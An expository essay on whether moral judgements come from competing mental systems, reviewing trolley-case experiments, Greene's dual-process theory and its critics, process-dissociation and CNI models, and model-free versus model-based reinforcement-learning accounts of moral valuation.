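# Moral judgement as the work of competing mental systems, and its relation to idealised moral verdicts

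## What does it mean to say that a moral judgement comes from competing systems?

A moral judgement is a person's answer to whether an act is right, wrong or permissible. Many psychologists think that more than one mental process contributes to this answer, that each evaluates the act in its own way, and that the processes sometimes favour opposite answers. On this view, hard moral questions often produce such conflicts within one person. This idea comes from moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements, but it also matters to moral philosophy, because philosophers often appeal to what a person would judge after learning all the facts and thinking carefully. If several processes with different methods produce a person's judgements, these philosophers need to explain how careful thought would resolve a conflict between the processes, and whether it would resolve it the same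 way every time.

### The trolley cases

Much of the research relies on hypothetical emergencies that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. His body will stop the trolley, but he will die. In both cases, intervening saves five people and kills one.

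The footbridge and switch cases differ in more than one respect, though. In the footbridge case, the man's body stops the trolley. In the switch case, the death is a side effect, and the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. The footbridge case also involves pushing someone. The trapdoor case separates these features. The man stands on a trapdoor, and the bystander drops him onto the track by working a switch, so the plan still uses his body but nobody pushes him.

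*Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) compared four versions of a story about a bystander named Joe. Joe is too light to stop a trolley himself, but he can save five railway workmen by sending a sixth, who wears a heavy backpack, off a bridge and onto the tracks. He pushes the man with his hands, pushes him with a pole, works a trapdoor switch while standing next to him, or works the switch from a distance. Each participant read one version and rated the act's moral acceptability on a nine-point scale. Neither Joe's distance from the man nor touching him made a detectable difference. Pushing him lowered the ratings, which were about 0.4 of a standard deviation lower for the pole than for the nearby switch. Greene and his colleagues called this factor personal force, meaning force that the agent's muscles generate and that acts directly on the victim.

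In a further experiment, personal force lowered ratings only when the harm was part of Joe's plan. In one story, Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and he knocks a man to his death on the way. Participants rated this no worse than stories without pushing. They gave lower ratings when Joe had to shove the man aside to get past.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in a variant where the side track loops back so that the one person's body stops the trolley, and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country. Every participant answered all three cases, so the 30-point gap between switch and footbridge means that in the average country at least three in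 ten participants accepted the sacrifice in the switch case and rejected it in the footbridge case.

The sample was far from representative. The researchers estimated that about a third were young, college-educated men, and the near-even split on the footbridge case is a much weaker rejection than older studies found. The ranking of the cases is the more reliable result. Awad and colleagues took it as a reason to look for an explanation in basic cognitive processes rather than local custom. A later paper, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, fairly objects that they had no direct evidence for that step.

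### Utilitarian and deontological judgements

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best total outcome for everyone it affects. Deontological theories hold that rules, rights and duties forbid or require some acts even when violating them would produce a better total outcome. Psychologists use both words to classify conclusions rather than theories.

The usage comes largely from the psychologist Joshua Greene. *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* proposes classifying a judgement by the theory that can most easily justify it, whatever reasoning produced it. A characteristically utilitarian judgement favours the act with the better total outcome. A characteristically deontological judgement forbids or requires an act because of the kind of act it is. So when Thomson, a deontologist, concludes that a bystander may turn the trolley, she makes a characteristically utilitarian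 judgement. A utilitarian who condemns a surgeon for killing one patient to supply organs to five makes a characteristically deontological one. Greene usually writes "consequentialist" rather than "utilitarian", using the name of the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs.

Greene considers the objection that a flash of horror at pushing someone cannot count as a deontological judgement, because deontology concerns respect for moral rules. He replies that the definition leaves the cause of the judgement open so that experiments can investigate it. The label therefore reveals little about what a person cares about. Someone who approves of the push out of indifference to the man's death, with no thought for the five, still gives a characteristically utilitarian answer. Some psychologists therefore want a stricter test. The lecture notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*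 quote Gawronski and colleagues, who would call a judgement consequentialist only after confirming that it is sensitive to consequences.

### From Plato to "competing subsystems"

People have long inferred from inner conflict that the mind has separate parts. In the *Republic*, Plato considers a thirsty man who wants to drink but holds back. He argues that the same thing cannot move towards an object and away from it at the same time and in the same respect, so the soul must have more than one part. He divides it into reason, appetite, and spirit, which is the source of anger and pride.

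In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that the mind is made of a great many small processes, each too simple to count as intelligent. In his example, a child playing with blocks has one process for building towers and another for wrecking them. If the two stay deadlocked for long, the larger process that includes both loses control to something else, such as hunger.

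Lawrence Kohlberg, who shaped moral psychology in the later twentieth century, treated moral judgement as a form of reasoning. Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people mostly judge by quick emotional intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene, Nystrom and colleagues used brain imaging to argue that both kinds of process matter and that they sometimes compete. They ended their abstract by suggesting that the long controversy over utilitarianism reflects a tension between "competing subsystems in the brain". They openly presented this as speculation about a dispute among philosophers, but it has since become a common way to describe ordinary moral judgement.

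Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) argue for the broader use in *Our multi-system moral psychology*. They accept that emotional intuition drives much of moral judgement, but deny that it drives all of it. People can state the principle behind some of their judgements but not others, and they change some judgements when an experimenter asks them to reason.

### What counts as a subsystem

Plato's argument does not establish that the mind has separate parts. The thirsty man may suspect that the water is bad and decide whether to drink by weighing that suspicion against his thirst in a single process. His reasons can conflict without belonging to different parts of his mind. A claim that the mind has competing parts needs a definition of "part" under which the claim could turn out to be false of someone.

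A subsystem is a mental process that responds to its own inputs, has its own way of turning them into a value for an act, and can disagree with other such processes in the same person. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* sets only two conditions. The processes must be independent, meaning that the circumstances that trigger them and shape their outputs do not completely overlap. They must also be divergent, meaning that one process can favour "right" where another favours "wrong".

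Control systems in nature are often independent without conflicting. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described how a housefly steers using about five separate, inflexible control systems. One lands the fly whenever a surface looms quickly enough in its view, and others control its height and heading. Each system has its own inputs and rules, but they need not clash, because height and heading are different quantities. Moral subsystems, if they exist, compete because they bear on the same question. *How moral dilemmas illuminate cognitive structure* traces the stubbornness of philosophical dilemmas to separable processes that give different answers to the same question.

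The rival hypothesis is a single process that weighs several inputs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person scores an act at 4 for the net lives it saves, subtracts 2 if it uses someone's body as a means and another 3 if it involves pushing, and approves of any act with a positive total. The switch case scores 4, the trapdoor case 2 and the footbridge case −1, so the person approves of the first two and rejects the third. Now suppose a second person has two subsystems. One responds to the number of lives saved and produces approval of strength 4 in every case. The other responds to the manner of the harm and produces disapproval of strength 0, 2 and 5 respectively. The stronger response determines the verdict. Both people reach the same verdict in each case, so no survey of trolley verdicts, however large, could tell them apart.

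Even if we accept that there are two inclinations, verdicts alone don't show how strong each one is. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* discusses a driver who can kill a pedestrian either by hitting her directly or by hitting a scaffold that collapses on her. If people find the scaffold version more acceptable, their aversion to harming her may be weaker, their concern for the greater good may be stronger, or both may have changed.

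Researchers therefore look for interference that affects one process but not the other. If slow, effortful thought produces characteristically utilitarian answers, a distracting memory task should delay those answers but not others. Brain damage offers a related test. In what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, damage to one region impairs one ability but not a second, while damage to another region impairs the second but not the first.

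Neither test is conclusive. Someone who thinks a single process produces the judgement can reply that counting lives takes effort, so distraction disrupts one input before any weighing begins. Selective interference is therefore better evidence for separate inputs than for separate valuations.

How hard a case feels may be more informative. Cushman (2013) points out that the dual-system theory explains why the footbridge case seems a harder dilemma than the switch case: both systems respond to the push, but only the deliberate one responds to the switch. On the invented numbers above, a contest of 40 against 39 would be exactly as hard as one of 2 against 1 for a single process that kept only its total. If people hesitate longer or feel more torn in the first contest, the opposing values must survive in some form until late in the process. A single process could keep a record of its inputs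 as well as their sum, but it would then resemble a pair of subsystems with another component deciding between them.

### Marr's three levels

Part of the dispute over whether moral judgement comes from one system or two disappears once the parties specify what kind of description they are giving. Marr argued that understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

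The top level concerns what problem the device solves and why it solves that one. A cash register adds because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and that returning an item cancels its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The middle level concerns the representation and the algorithm, for example decimal digits added from right to left with a carry. The bottom level concerns the physical mechanism. The same algorithm may run on different mechanisms, such as the register's wires and transistors or a child with a pencil.

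The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a claim about competition can be true at one level and false at another. Suppose a shop totals every bill twice, once exactly and once by rounding each price to the nearest pound. The two algorithms compete in that they sometimes give different totals, but they serve the same goal of calculating what the customer owes.

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues propose that moral thinking aims at the agreement people would reach if they could negotiate, and that people who lack the time or information to bargain use shortcuts that approximate it. On this view, two shortcuts could give conflicting verdicts on the footbridge case while approximating the same agreement. How a person comes to use one process over another is still disputed. A commentary, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026),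 argues that the processes may form less of a hierarchy than Levine and colleagues suppose, and that computing capacity alone does not determine which of them a person uses.

The number of processes in an algorithm can also differ from the number of mechanisms that carry it out. *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind* (Bammel, 2024) quotes a footnote in which Greene concedes that a computer with a single processor in a single place could run a dual-process psychology, but adds that the brain generally doesn't work this way, and that distinct neural systems usually do distinct kinds of processing. Bammel doubts that we can safely assume this. If the brain is one interconnected system whose networks specialise only by degrees and change over time, then Greene's two independent processes don't correspond neatly to anything in it, although looser differences between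 kinds of moral judgement could remain. Conversely, two brain regions might each supply one term of a single sum, in which case there would be two mechanisms but no competition between them.

Marr's own example of a conflict is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that appears to flip between two orientations. He thought a network of neurons with two stable states must be part of the explanation, but an account that left out the fact that the drawing fits two different cubes equally well would satisfy few people. Similarly, a rivalry between brain regions would explain how a person wavers over the footbridge case, but it would leave open whether the case itself supports two reasonable evaluations.

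### What people judge, what they would judge, and what is right

A verdict is the judgement a person actually gives on a case at a particular time. Experiments and surveys measure verdicts, and the wording of the question affects them. Greene and colleagues asked whether it was acceptable for Joe to push the workman, while Awad and colleagues asked what the man at the tracks should do. A person can consistently think the push is acceptable without thinking that the man should do it.

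An idealised verdict is the judgement the same person would give under specified better conditions, such as full information and careful reflection, though philosophers disagree about which conditions to specify. It can differ from the person's actual verdict for ordinary reasons. Greene and colleagues asked their participants afterwards how they thought Joe's plan would turn out. Those who expected a worse result than the story described rated the act less acceptable. Some of them may have rejected the plan because they doubted it would work, and might have answered differently if they had accepted that a man with a backpack can stop a trolley.

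Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, imagines a friend who telephones from the tracks for moral advice. Hardly anyone would reply that it depends on whether the friend has to push the man or can use a switch, yet personal force does affect people's verdicts. A person who learned this about themselves might stop objecting to the push, or might start objecting to using a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor. Reflection gives them a reason to treat the two cases alike, but does not settle which answer to give up.

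Whether pushing the man is wrong is a separate question. Greene distinguishes the descriptive trolley problem of explaining people's responses from the normative one of finding out when such sacrifices are justified. He notes that even a principle that fits all of a person's considered judgements is backed only by their mutual support, not by a proof from first principles. Some philosophers think that rightness is just what suitably idealised people would judge to be right. A person with two conflicting idealised verdicts on the footbridge case would threaten their theory. Others think that rightness does not depend on anyone's attitudes, so they can say that at least one of the two verdicts is mistaken.

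## What evidence is there that separate systems conflict?

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory is the most heavily tested account of moral conflict within a person. According to the theory, automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgements, while controlled reasoning, which is slower and takes effort, drives characteristically utilitarian ones. The emotional response usually determines the judgement in the footbridge case, but it is much weaker in the switch case, so reasoning usually determines the judgement there.

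Several predictions follow. Cases like the footbridge should produce more activity in brain areas involved in emotion, and utilitarian answers to them should come with more activity in areas involved in self-control. People who approve of pushing should take longer to answer than people who reject it, because they must overcome their initial response. Distracting or hurrying people should hinder utilitarian answers but not deontological ones. Damage that blunts emotion should make utilitarian answers more common, and a drug that strengthens people's aversion to causing harm should make them rarer.

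The predictions about speed depend on more than the existence of two systems. In lecture notes on moral psychology, Butterfill reduces the theory to the claim that there are two processes, one faster than the other. It is then an extra assumption that the slower process produces the utilitarian answers. If utilitarian answers turn out not to be slow, that assumption may be wrong even if there are two processes.

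### Brain imaging

*An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, Sommerville and colleagues, 2001) reports two experiments with nine people in each. The participants judged 60 dilemmas while a scanner recorded changes in blood flow in their brains. Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. The researchers classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the act would seriously injure particular people and did not merely deflect an existing threat, and as "impersonal" otherwise. The footbridge case was personal, while the switch case and a case about keeping the money from a lost wallet were impersonal.

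Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus, all of which earlier studies had linked to emotion. They produced less activity in areas linked to working memory, although the difference in one of these areas, the middle frontal gyrus, did not reappear in the second experiment. The comparison was between types of dilemma, so it could not show that people who approved of a harmful act used different parts of the brain from people who rejected it.

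The 2004 study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, compared different answers to the same type of dilemma, such as the crying baby case, in which townspeople are hiding from enemy soldiers and someone must decide whether to smother a baby whose cries would give them all away. The study measured difficulty by how long people took to answer. In difficult personal dilemmas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which contributes to abstract reasoning and cognitive control, was more active when people approved of the harm than when they rejected it. Difficult dilemmas also produced more activity than easy ones in the anterior cingulate cortex, which, according to one influential theory, detects conflict between competing responses.

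These results fit Greene's theory, but they would fit other theories too. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the anterior cingulate may detect errors instead of conflicts, and that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex contributes to many kinds of decision. Activity in an area with many functions does not show which function it is performing. They also note a 2004 finding that activity in a part of the posterior cingulate linked to emotion predicted utilitarian answers. Greene and his co-authors acknowledged at the time that this challenged any simple pairing of utilitarian judgement with cognition and deontological judgement with emotion.

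### Response times

In the second of the 2001 experiments, participants took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, which looked like direct evidence that they were overcoming an emotional response. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and found that the difference disappeared once they removed a handful of dilemmas. In these dilemmas the harm had no serious justification, so nearly everyone quickly rejected it. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted that the original result was an artefact but argued that later studies supported the theory without it.

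Greene also reported data that may help explain why utilitarian answers were not slower. In a later experiment, participants who rarely gave utilitarian answers were slow when they did, but participants who often gave them were faster with those answers than with deontological ones. He suspected that some additional process speeds up people with utilitarian leanings. A simpler explanation is that people are slow to give whichever answer is unusual for them.

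Baron and Gürçay (2017) designed a meta-analysis to rule out this effect of rarity. They estimated each participant's inclination towards utilitarian answers and each dilemma's tendency to elicit deontological ones. They then compared response times where the two balanced, making either answer equally likely. If utilitarian answers come from correcting an initial deontological response, they should still take longer at this point. Across 26 data sets, they did not take longer. Gürçay and Baron propose instead that both answers are usually available from the start and that people weigh them against each other.

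It is unclear whether Greene's theory should predict slow utilitarian answers because, as Quinlan and Cohen observe, it does not specify how the two systems compete. If they race and the first to finish determines the answer, the slow system cannot interfere with the fast one. If the mind waits for both to finish, deontological answers should be slow as well. Greene needs a mechanism between these two, and he has not described one precisely enough to make a numerical prediction.

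### Distraction and time pressure

Greene thought that a 2008 study with 82 participants answered McGuire and colleagues. Participants judged personal dilemmas in which the harm would do some real good and people usually disagree about the answer. In one condition they also watched a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed their utilitarian answers but had no detectable effect on the speed of their deontological ones. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains that the researchers had also expected distraction to reduce the number of utilitarian answers, but it did not.

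Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, used time pressure instead. In their first experiment, 189 students judged 20 dilemmas. Some could take as long as they liked. The others had about 4.4 seconds before a message told them to respond immediately, and then two more seconds to answer. Time pressure reduced utilitarian answers to the dilemmas that usually divided people and took them a long time, as Greene's theory predicts. But it also reduced utilitarian answers to dilemmas where most people readily approved of the act, so perhaps people are simply more likely to say "no" when hurried.

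A second experiment, with 65 students, tested this by asking half of them whether it was appropriate to refuse to act, so that "no" became the utilitarian answer. Everyone answered within six seconds and then again with no time limit. Participants gave more utilitarian answers the second time, but reliably only in the high-conflict dilemmas, and this held for both wordings. Averaged over all the dilemmas, however, extra time raised the share of utilitarian answers from 42% to 47% among students asked about refusing and left it almost unchanged among those asked about acting.

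Other results went against the theory. Cummins and Cummins expected the most conflict, and so the slowest answers, in dilemmas where someone uses personal force to harm a victim intentionally. With unlimited time, students took 4.33 seconds over these and 6.19 seconds over dilemmas where the harm was a side effect and involved no personal force. Greene could reply that people answer quickly when the emotional response is very strong, and slowly only when the competing responses are about equally strong. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both fast and slow answers could then count as signs of a strong emotional response.

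In Cummins and Cummins's third experiment, 45 students rated how pleasant they found photographs of houses before giving their verdicts. If negative emotion produces deontological answers, a pleasant distraction should have weakened that emotion and raised approval of the sacrifice. Instead, approval was 20% in the crying baby case, compared with 40% in a control group, and 27% rather than 58% in Sophie's Choice, where a parent must give up one child to save another. Students who counted windows in the same photographs did not differ reliably from the control group. The result is puzzling but not decisive, because the photographs had no detectable effect in the other four dilemmas and Cummins and Cummins did not measure whether looking at them improved anyone's mood.

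Larger studies have been less favourable to the theory. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, assigned 1,102 people to answer either under time pressure or after a delay. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. In another group of 311 people, giving some of them a memory task made no significant difference either.

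Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies used distraction, fatigue, instructions or time limits intended to encourage or inhibit deliberation. On average, conditions that favoured deliberation raised utilitarian judgement by 0.06 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). Small studies with results unfavourable to the theory seemed to be missing from the literature. Correcting for this changed the estimate to −0.02 with one method and to −0.11 with another, which tends to overcorrect.

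Rehren's analysis concerns verdicts, so it does not count against the slowing that Greene's group found in 2008. The studies also varied a good deal, and those that confirmed that their manipulation had worked showed a small effect of 0.11 in the predicted direction. Still, if deliberation were the main source of utilitarian answers, interfering with it should change more verdicts than this. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) reviews studies on both sides and describes the influence of distraction on responses to sacrificial dilemmas as still in dispute.

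Bago and De Neys (2019) looked for utilitarian intuitions directly by asking participants to give the first answer that came to mind and then to answer again after reflection. According to Quinlan and Cohen, about 74% of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times, 11% changed from deontological to utilitarian and 10% were deontological both times. So roughly seven in eight of the participants' final utilitarian answers had also been utilitarian at first. This is good evidence that people can reach such answers without much deliberation. It is weaker evidence about the footbridge case, because about 85% of the final answers were utilitarian, and there is little for deliberation to correct when people find the utilitarian option so acceptable.

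### Brain damage and serotonin

The evidence from patients is stronger. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that people need for normal social emotions. In dilemmas where a highly aversive act would benefit many people, the patients gave utilitarian answers far more often than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Greene puts the ratio of utilitarian answers between the patients and the control group at about five to one. Six patients is a very small sample, but other researchers have since found the same tendency in patients with similar damage.

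Moll and de Oliveira-Souza thought that this result undermined Greene's theory. The damage seemed to include prefrontal tissue that the 2004 study had linked to utilitarian judgement, so the patients should have become less utilitarian. Greene replied that the important damage was nearer the midline and had removed the emotional reaction that the patients' reasoning would otherwise have had to overcome. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2018) gives him some support. It reports that such patients answer faster than other people and show weaker skin responses, a sign of lower emotional arousal. But they also tend to ignore intentions when they judge attempted or accidental harms, so they may have lost more than an aversion to violence.

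Damage to the hippocampus has the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) compared patients who had damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain with matched healthy people, 16 participants in all. The patients approved of harm much less often in high-conflict personal dilemmas, but gave normal answers in low-conflict ones. The hippocampus helps people remember and imagine events, so the patients may have struggled to picture what would happen to the people they could save. Verfaellie and colleagues reported similar results in 2021, though Craver and colleagues had found no such change in 2016.

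Together, these studies fall just short of the double dissociation that would suggest two systems. Both use the same measure, the proportion of harmful acts that people approve of, and find that damage can raise or lower it. A single process with two inputs would produce the same results if one injury weakened the aversion to the act and another weakened the thought of the lives saved.

Researchers can use drugs to temporarily alter one influence on moral judgement in healthy people. Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of the neurotransmitter serotonin, and compared it with a placebo and another drug. Citalopram made participants more likely to judge harmful acts forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. Participants also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the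 other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Citalopram made them less likely to hurt the other player financially by rejecting an unfair offer. Both effects were stronger in people with high empathy.

Crockett and her colleagues concluded that serotonin increases people's aversion to harming others. A later review, *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (2013), discusses a related hypothesis, that serotonin makes people hold back whenever they expect something bad to happen. A general reluctance to act could also make people reject the sacrifice in a trolley case, but it would not easily explain why citalopram changed judgements only about emotionally vivid harms. The experiment therefore supports a causal role for emotion, though it doesn't show that emotion was competing with a separate reasoning system.

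### Do sacrificial dilemmas measure utilitarian thinking?

Kahane and Shackel (2008) objected that researchers had chosen many of their dilemmas without checking whether these set utilitarian considerations against deontological ones. They showed the dilemmas from the 2007 study of prefrontal patients to five professional philosophers, who judged that only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones involved such a choice. Greene's later emphasis on high-conflict dilemmas partly meets this objection, because the harm in those dilemmas has a clear benefit.

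Kahane (2012) makes a deeper objection in *On the Wrong Track*. Someone who hesitates over the footbridge case before approving of the push may have weighed a duty not to kill against a duty to save lives. A strict utilitarian recognises no independent duty not to kill, so this deliberation conflicts with utilitarianism even when it ends in the utilitarian answer. Kahane suspects that slow, effortful judgements are distinctive in being counterintuitive, whatever their content. He cites an imaging study in which counterintuitive judgements had similar neural correlates whether utilitarian or deontological. Greene and two colleagues disputed this, reporting that reflection favours utilitarian answers about lying as well as physical harm.

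Approval of the sacrifice can also come from caring less about the victim. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Gleichgerrcht and Young, 2013) found that people with little concern for others gave more utilitarian answers. Kahane and colleagues reported in 2015 that such answers were associated with smaller donations to charity and weaker identification with humanity as a whole.

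This creates a problem for Greene's causal claim, but it does not refute his definition, which leaves the cause of a judgement open. If some people approve of the push out of calculation and others out of indifference, the proportion who approve cannot measure how much people are calculating.

### Estimating the two tendencies separately

In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a method from memory research, called process dissociation, to deal with this problem. They added congruent dilemmas, in which the harmful act would do more damage than it prevented, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise only bruise five people. Utilitarian and deontological considerations both count against pushing him, whereas they conflict in an incongruent dilemma such as the original footbridge case.

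The method estimates two probabilities. *U* is the probability that a person's answer follows the better outcome. *D* is the probability that, if it does not, the answer follows the norm against harm. If neither guides the answer, the model assumes that the person approves of the harm. The probability of rejecting the harm is then:

- in congruent dilemmas, *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*
- in incongruent dilemmas, (1 − *U*) × *D*

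Subtracting the second expression from the first gives *U*. Dividing the rejection rate in incongruent dilemmas by 1 − *U* gives *D*.

Suppose Ann and Ben both reject 45% of the harms in incongruent dilemmas. A standard trolley experiment could not distinguish them. In congruent dilemmas, however, Ann rejects 90% and Ben only 60%. Ann's *U* is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, and her *D* is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82. Ben's *U* is 0.15 and his *D* about 0.53. Ben is less sensitive than Ann to both considerations, and the two differences offset each other, so he approves of sacrifices as often as she does.

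These estimates assume that outcomes take priority and that the norm against harm applies only when outcomes do not determine the answer. If we reverse that order, the same answers give Ann a *D* of 0.45 and a *U* of about 0.82. Since the method fits two numbers with two unknowns, her answers cannot show which order is correct. Quinlan and Cohen also object that the model treats every non-utilitarian answer as an absence of utilitarian thinking, and never as a failed attempt at it.

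Process dissociation nevertheless gives Greene's theory a fairer test. If the theory is right, distraction should lower *U* but not change *D*, and Conway and Gawronski found this pattern in an experiment with 56 students. When Rehren pooled 12 studies of this kind, conditions that favoured deliberation raised *U* by 0.11 of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.23. This effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small and uncertain.

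Gawronski and colleagues introduced a successor, the CNI model, in 2017. It adds dilemmas in which a norm requires someone to act, such as a duty to rescue, so that following norms no longer always means doing nothing. *C* is the probability that consequences determine the answer. *N* is the probability that norms do if consequences do not. *I* is the probability that a person guided by neither chooses inaction. The probability that someone chooses to act is:

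| | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) |
| Norm requires acting | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) |

The CNI model estimates three unknowns from four observed rates, so it can fail to fit the data, which is an advantage over its predecessor. It also separates respect for norms from a general preference for doing nothing. A memory task that Gawronski and his colleagues gave participants increased the preference for inaction without reliably reducing sensitivity to consequences. Some of the earlier evidence that distraction impairs utilitarian thinking may therefore reflect a preference for inaction instead. The model still assumes that consequences take priority over norms and that neither process produces errors.

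### The theory without fast and slow

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) argues that psychologists in several fields have wrongly assumed that intuition cannot produce some answers. On his view, a moral dilemma can trigger both a utilitarian and a deontological intuition, and people deliberate when the two are close in strength.

Greene replied the same year. He accepted that neither kind of answer is reliably faster and stopped describing the systems as fast and slow. He still claimed that they are distinct, relying mainly on evidence from patients with brain damage. He added a 2022 study by van Honk and colleagues to the studies of prefrontal and hippocampal damage. They found more deontological judgement after damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region that contributes to goal-directed choice. He now follows Cushman in contrasting two ways of learning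 what to value. Greene argues that the deontological response is still the more emotional one because it rests on a feeling that the act is wrong, and that feeling responds to details, such as pushing, that people find hard to defend.

Guzmán and colleagues (2022) raised a different challenge with a wartime dilemma in which participants could choose how many civilians to sacrifice to save a larger number of soldiers. Many chose intermediate numbers, and their choices changed consistently with the number of civilians who had to die for each soldier saved. If one system simply defeated the other, people should have chosen an extreme. Greene disputed that this counted against his dual-process model, and *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) answered that no version of the model can explain such rational compromises. But a model in which two systems each contribute to a common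 total could still produce intermediate answers.

Quinlan and Cohen would go further and abandon the theory. They argue that when researchers classify answers as utilitarian or deontological, and then treat those answers as evidence of two kinds of reasoning, they assume what they are supposed to be testing. People might use a third kind of reasoning, or make mistakes. This is a good reason not to infer from one answer how a person reasoned. The objection is less damaging to the studies of patients, because random mistakes should affect all sorts of dilemmas, whereas the prefrontal patients gave abnormal answers mainly when the dilemma involved personal harm.

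The evidence that people experience a conflict is stronger than the evidence about what is conflicting. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, had people judge dilemmas while remembering patterns of dots. Even those who gave deontological answers were less confident, and found the decision harder, when saving more lives required harming someone than when saving lives and avoiding harm favoured the same answer. A more demanding memory task did not reduce this effect, so they seem to have noticed the case for the sacrifice without much deliberation. The studies of patients and of serotonin suggest that the opposing considerations depend on partly different biological mechanisms. They do not establish that a fast emotional system opposes a slow rational one, and most of the evidence on timing counts against that claim. Greene himself wrote in 2009 that a single system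 could in principle perform the functions of both, by combining a utilitarian principle with weights for how personal the harm is.

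## How could systems that learn in different ways vote on an act?

In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman argued, for two reasons, that Greene had divided the mind in the wrong place. First, the process behind a characteristically utilitarian judgement must involve feeling, because knowing that five is more than one doesn't move a person to act unless they also care whether people live or die. Second, the opposing process must involve more than feeling, because it has to tell a push from the flip of a switch. Cushman proposed that one system attaches value to actions, such as pushing someone, and another to outcomes, such as a death. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, made a similar proposal, added a third system and described how the three might combine.

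Both took their systems from research on reinforcement learning, which studies how animals and computer programs learn from reward and punishment. This research provides explicit rules for calculating the value of an act, which Greene's theory lacks.

### Two ways to value a push

A model-free system stores one number for each action in each kind of situation. The number estimates how well the action tends to turn out. After each experience, the system moves the estimate part of the way towards what actually happened. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, used a rule in 2025 that is equivalent to this:

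new *Q* = old *Q* + *α* × (*R* − old *Q*)

Here *Q* is the stored value of the action, *R* is the value of the result, and *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which measures how much better or worse the result was than expected.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small child has no view about pushing people, so *Q* starts at 0. Each push ends in tears and a scolding, together worth −4, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first push lowers *Q* to −2, the second to −3 and the third to −3.5, and further pushes bring it closer to −4. The system stores the number but no record of the tears or the scolding. When an experimenter later asks the child, now an adult, to imagine pushing a man off a footbridge, the number is still negative, even though this push would save five people. Flipping a switch has no such history, so its value stays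 near zero.

A model-based system instead works out what an action would lead to. It needs a model of the world, which gives the probability of each outcome after each action, and it needs a value for each outcome. The value of an action is then:

*Q*(action) = sum over all outcomes of *P*(outcome given action) × *V*(outcome)

If each death counts as −1, refraining in the footbridge case is worth −5 and a push that is certain to work is worth −1, so pushing is better by 4. If the push had only a 90% chance of stopping the trolley, and all six people would die if it failed, its value would be 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−6) = −1.5, and its advantage would shrink to 3.5. The result is the same whether the man falls because of a push or a trapdoor, as long as the outcomes and their probabilities are the same.

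The formula doesn't require a person to count lives equally, or to count only lives. A model-based system could give extra weight to a friend's life or to staying out of prison, and it would then recommend acts that utilitarians would reject. It favours the sacrifice only if the person mainly values lives and values them about equally.

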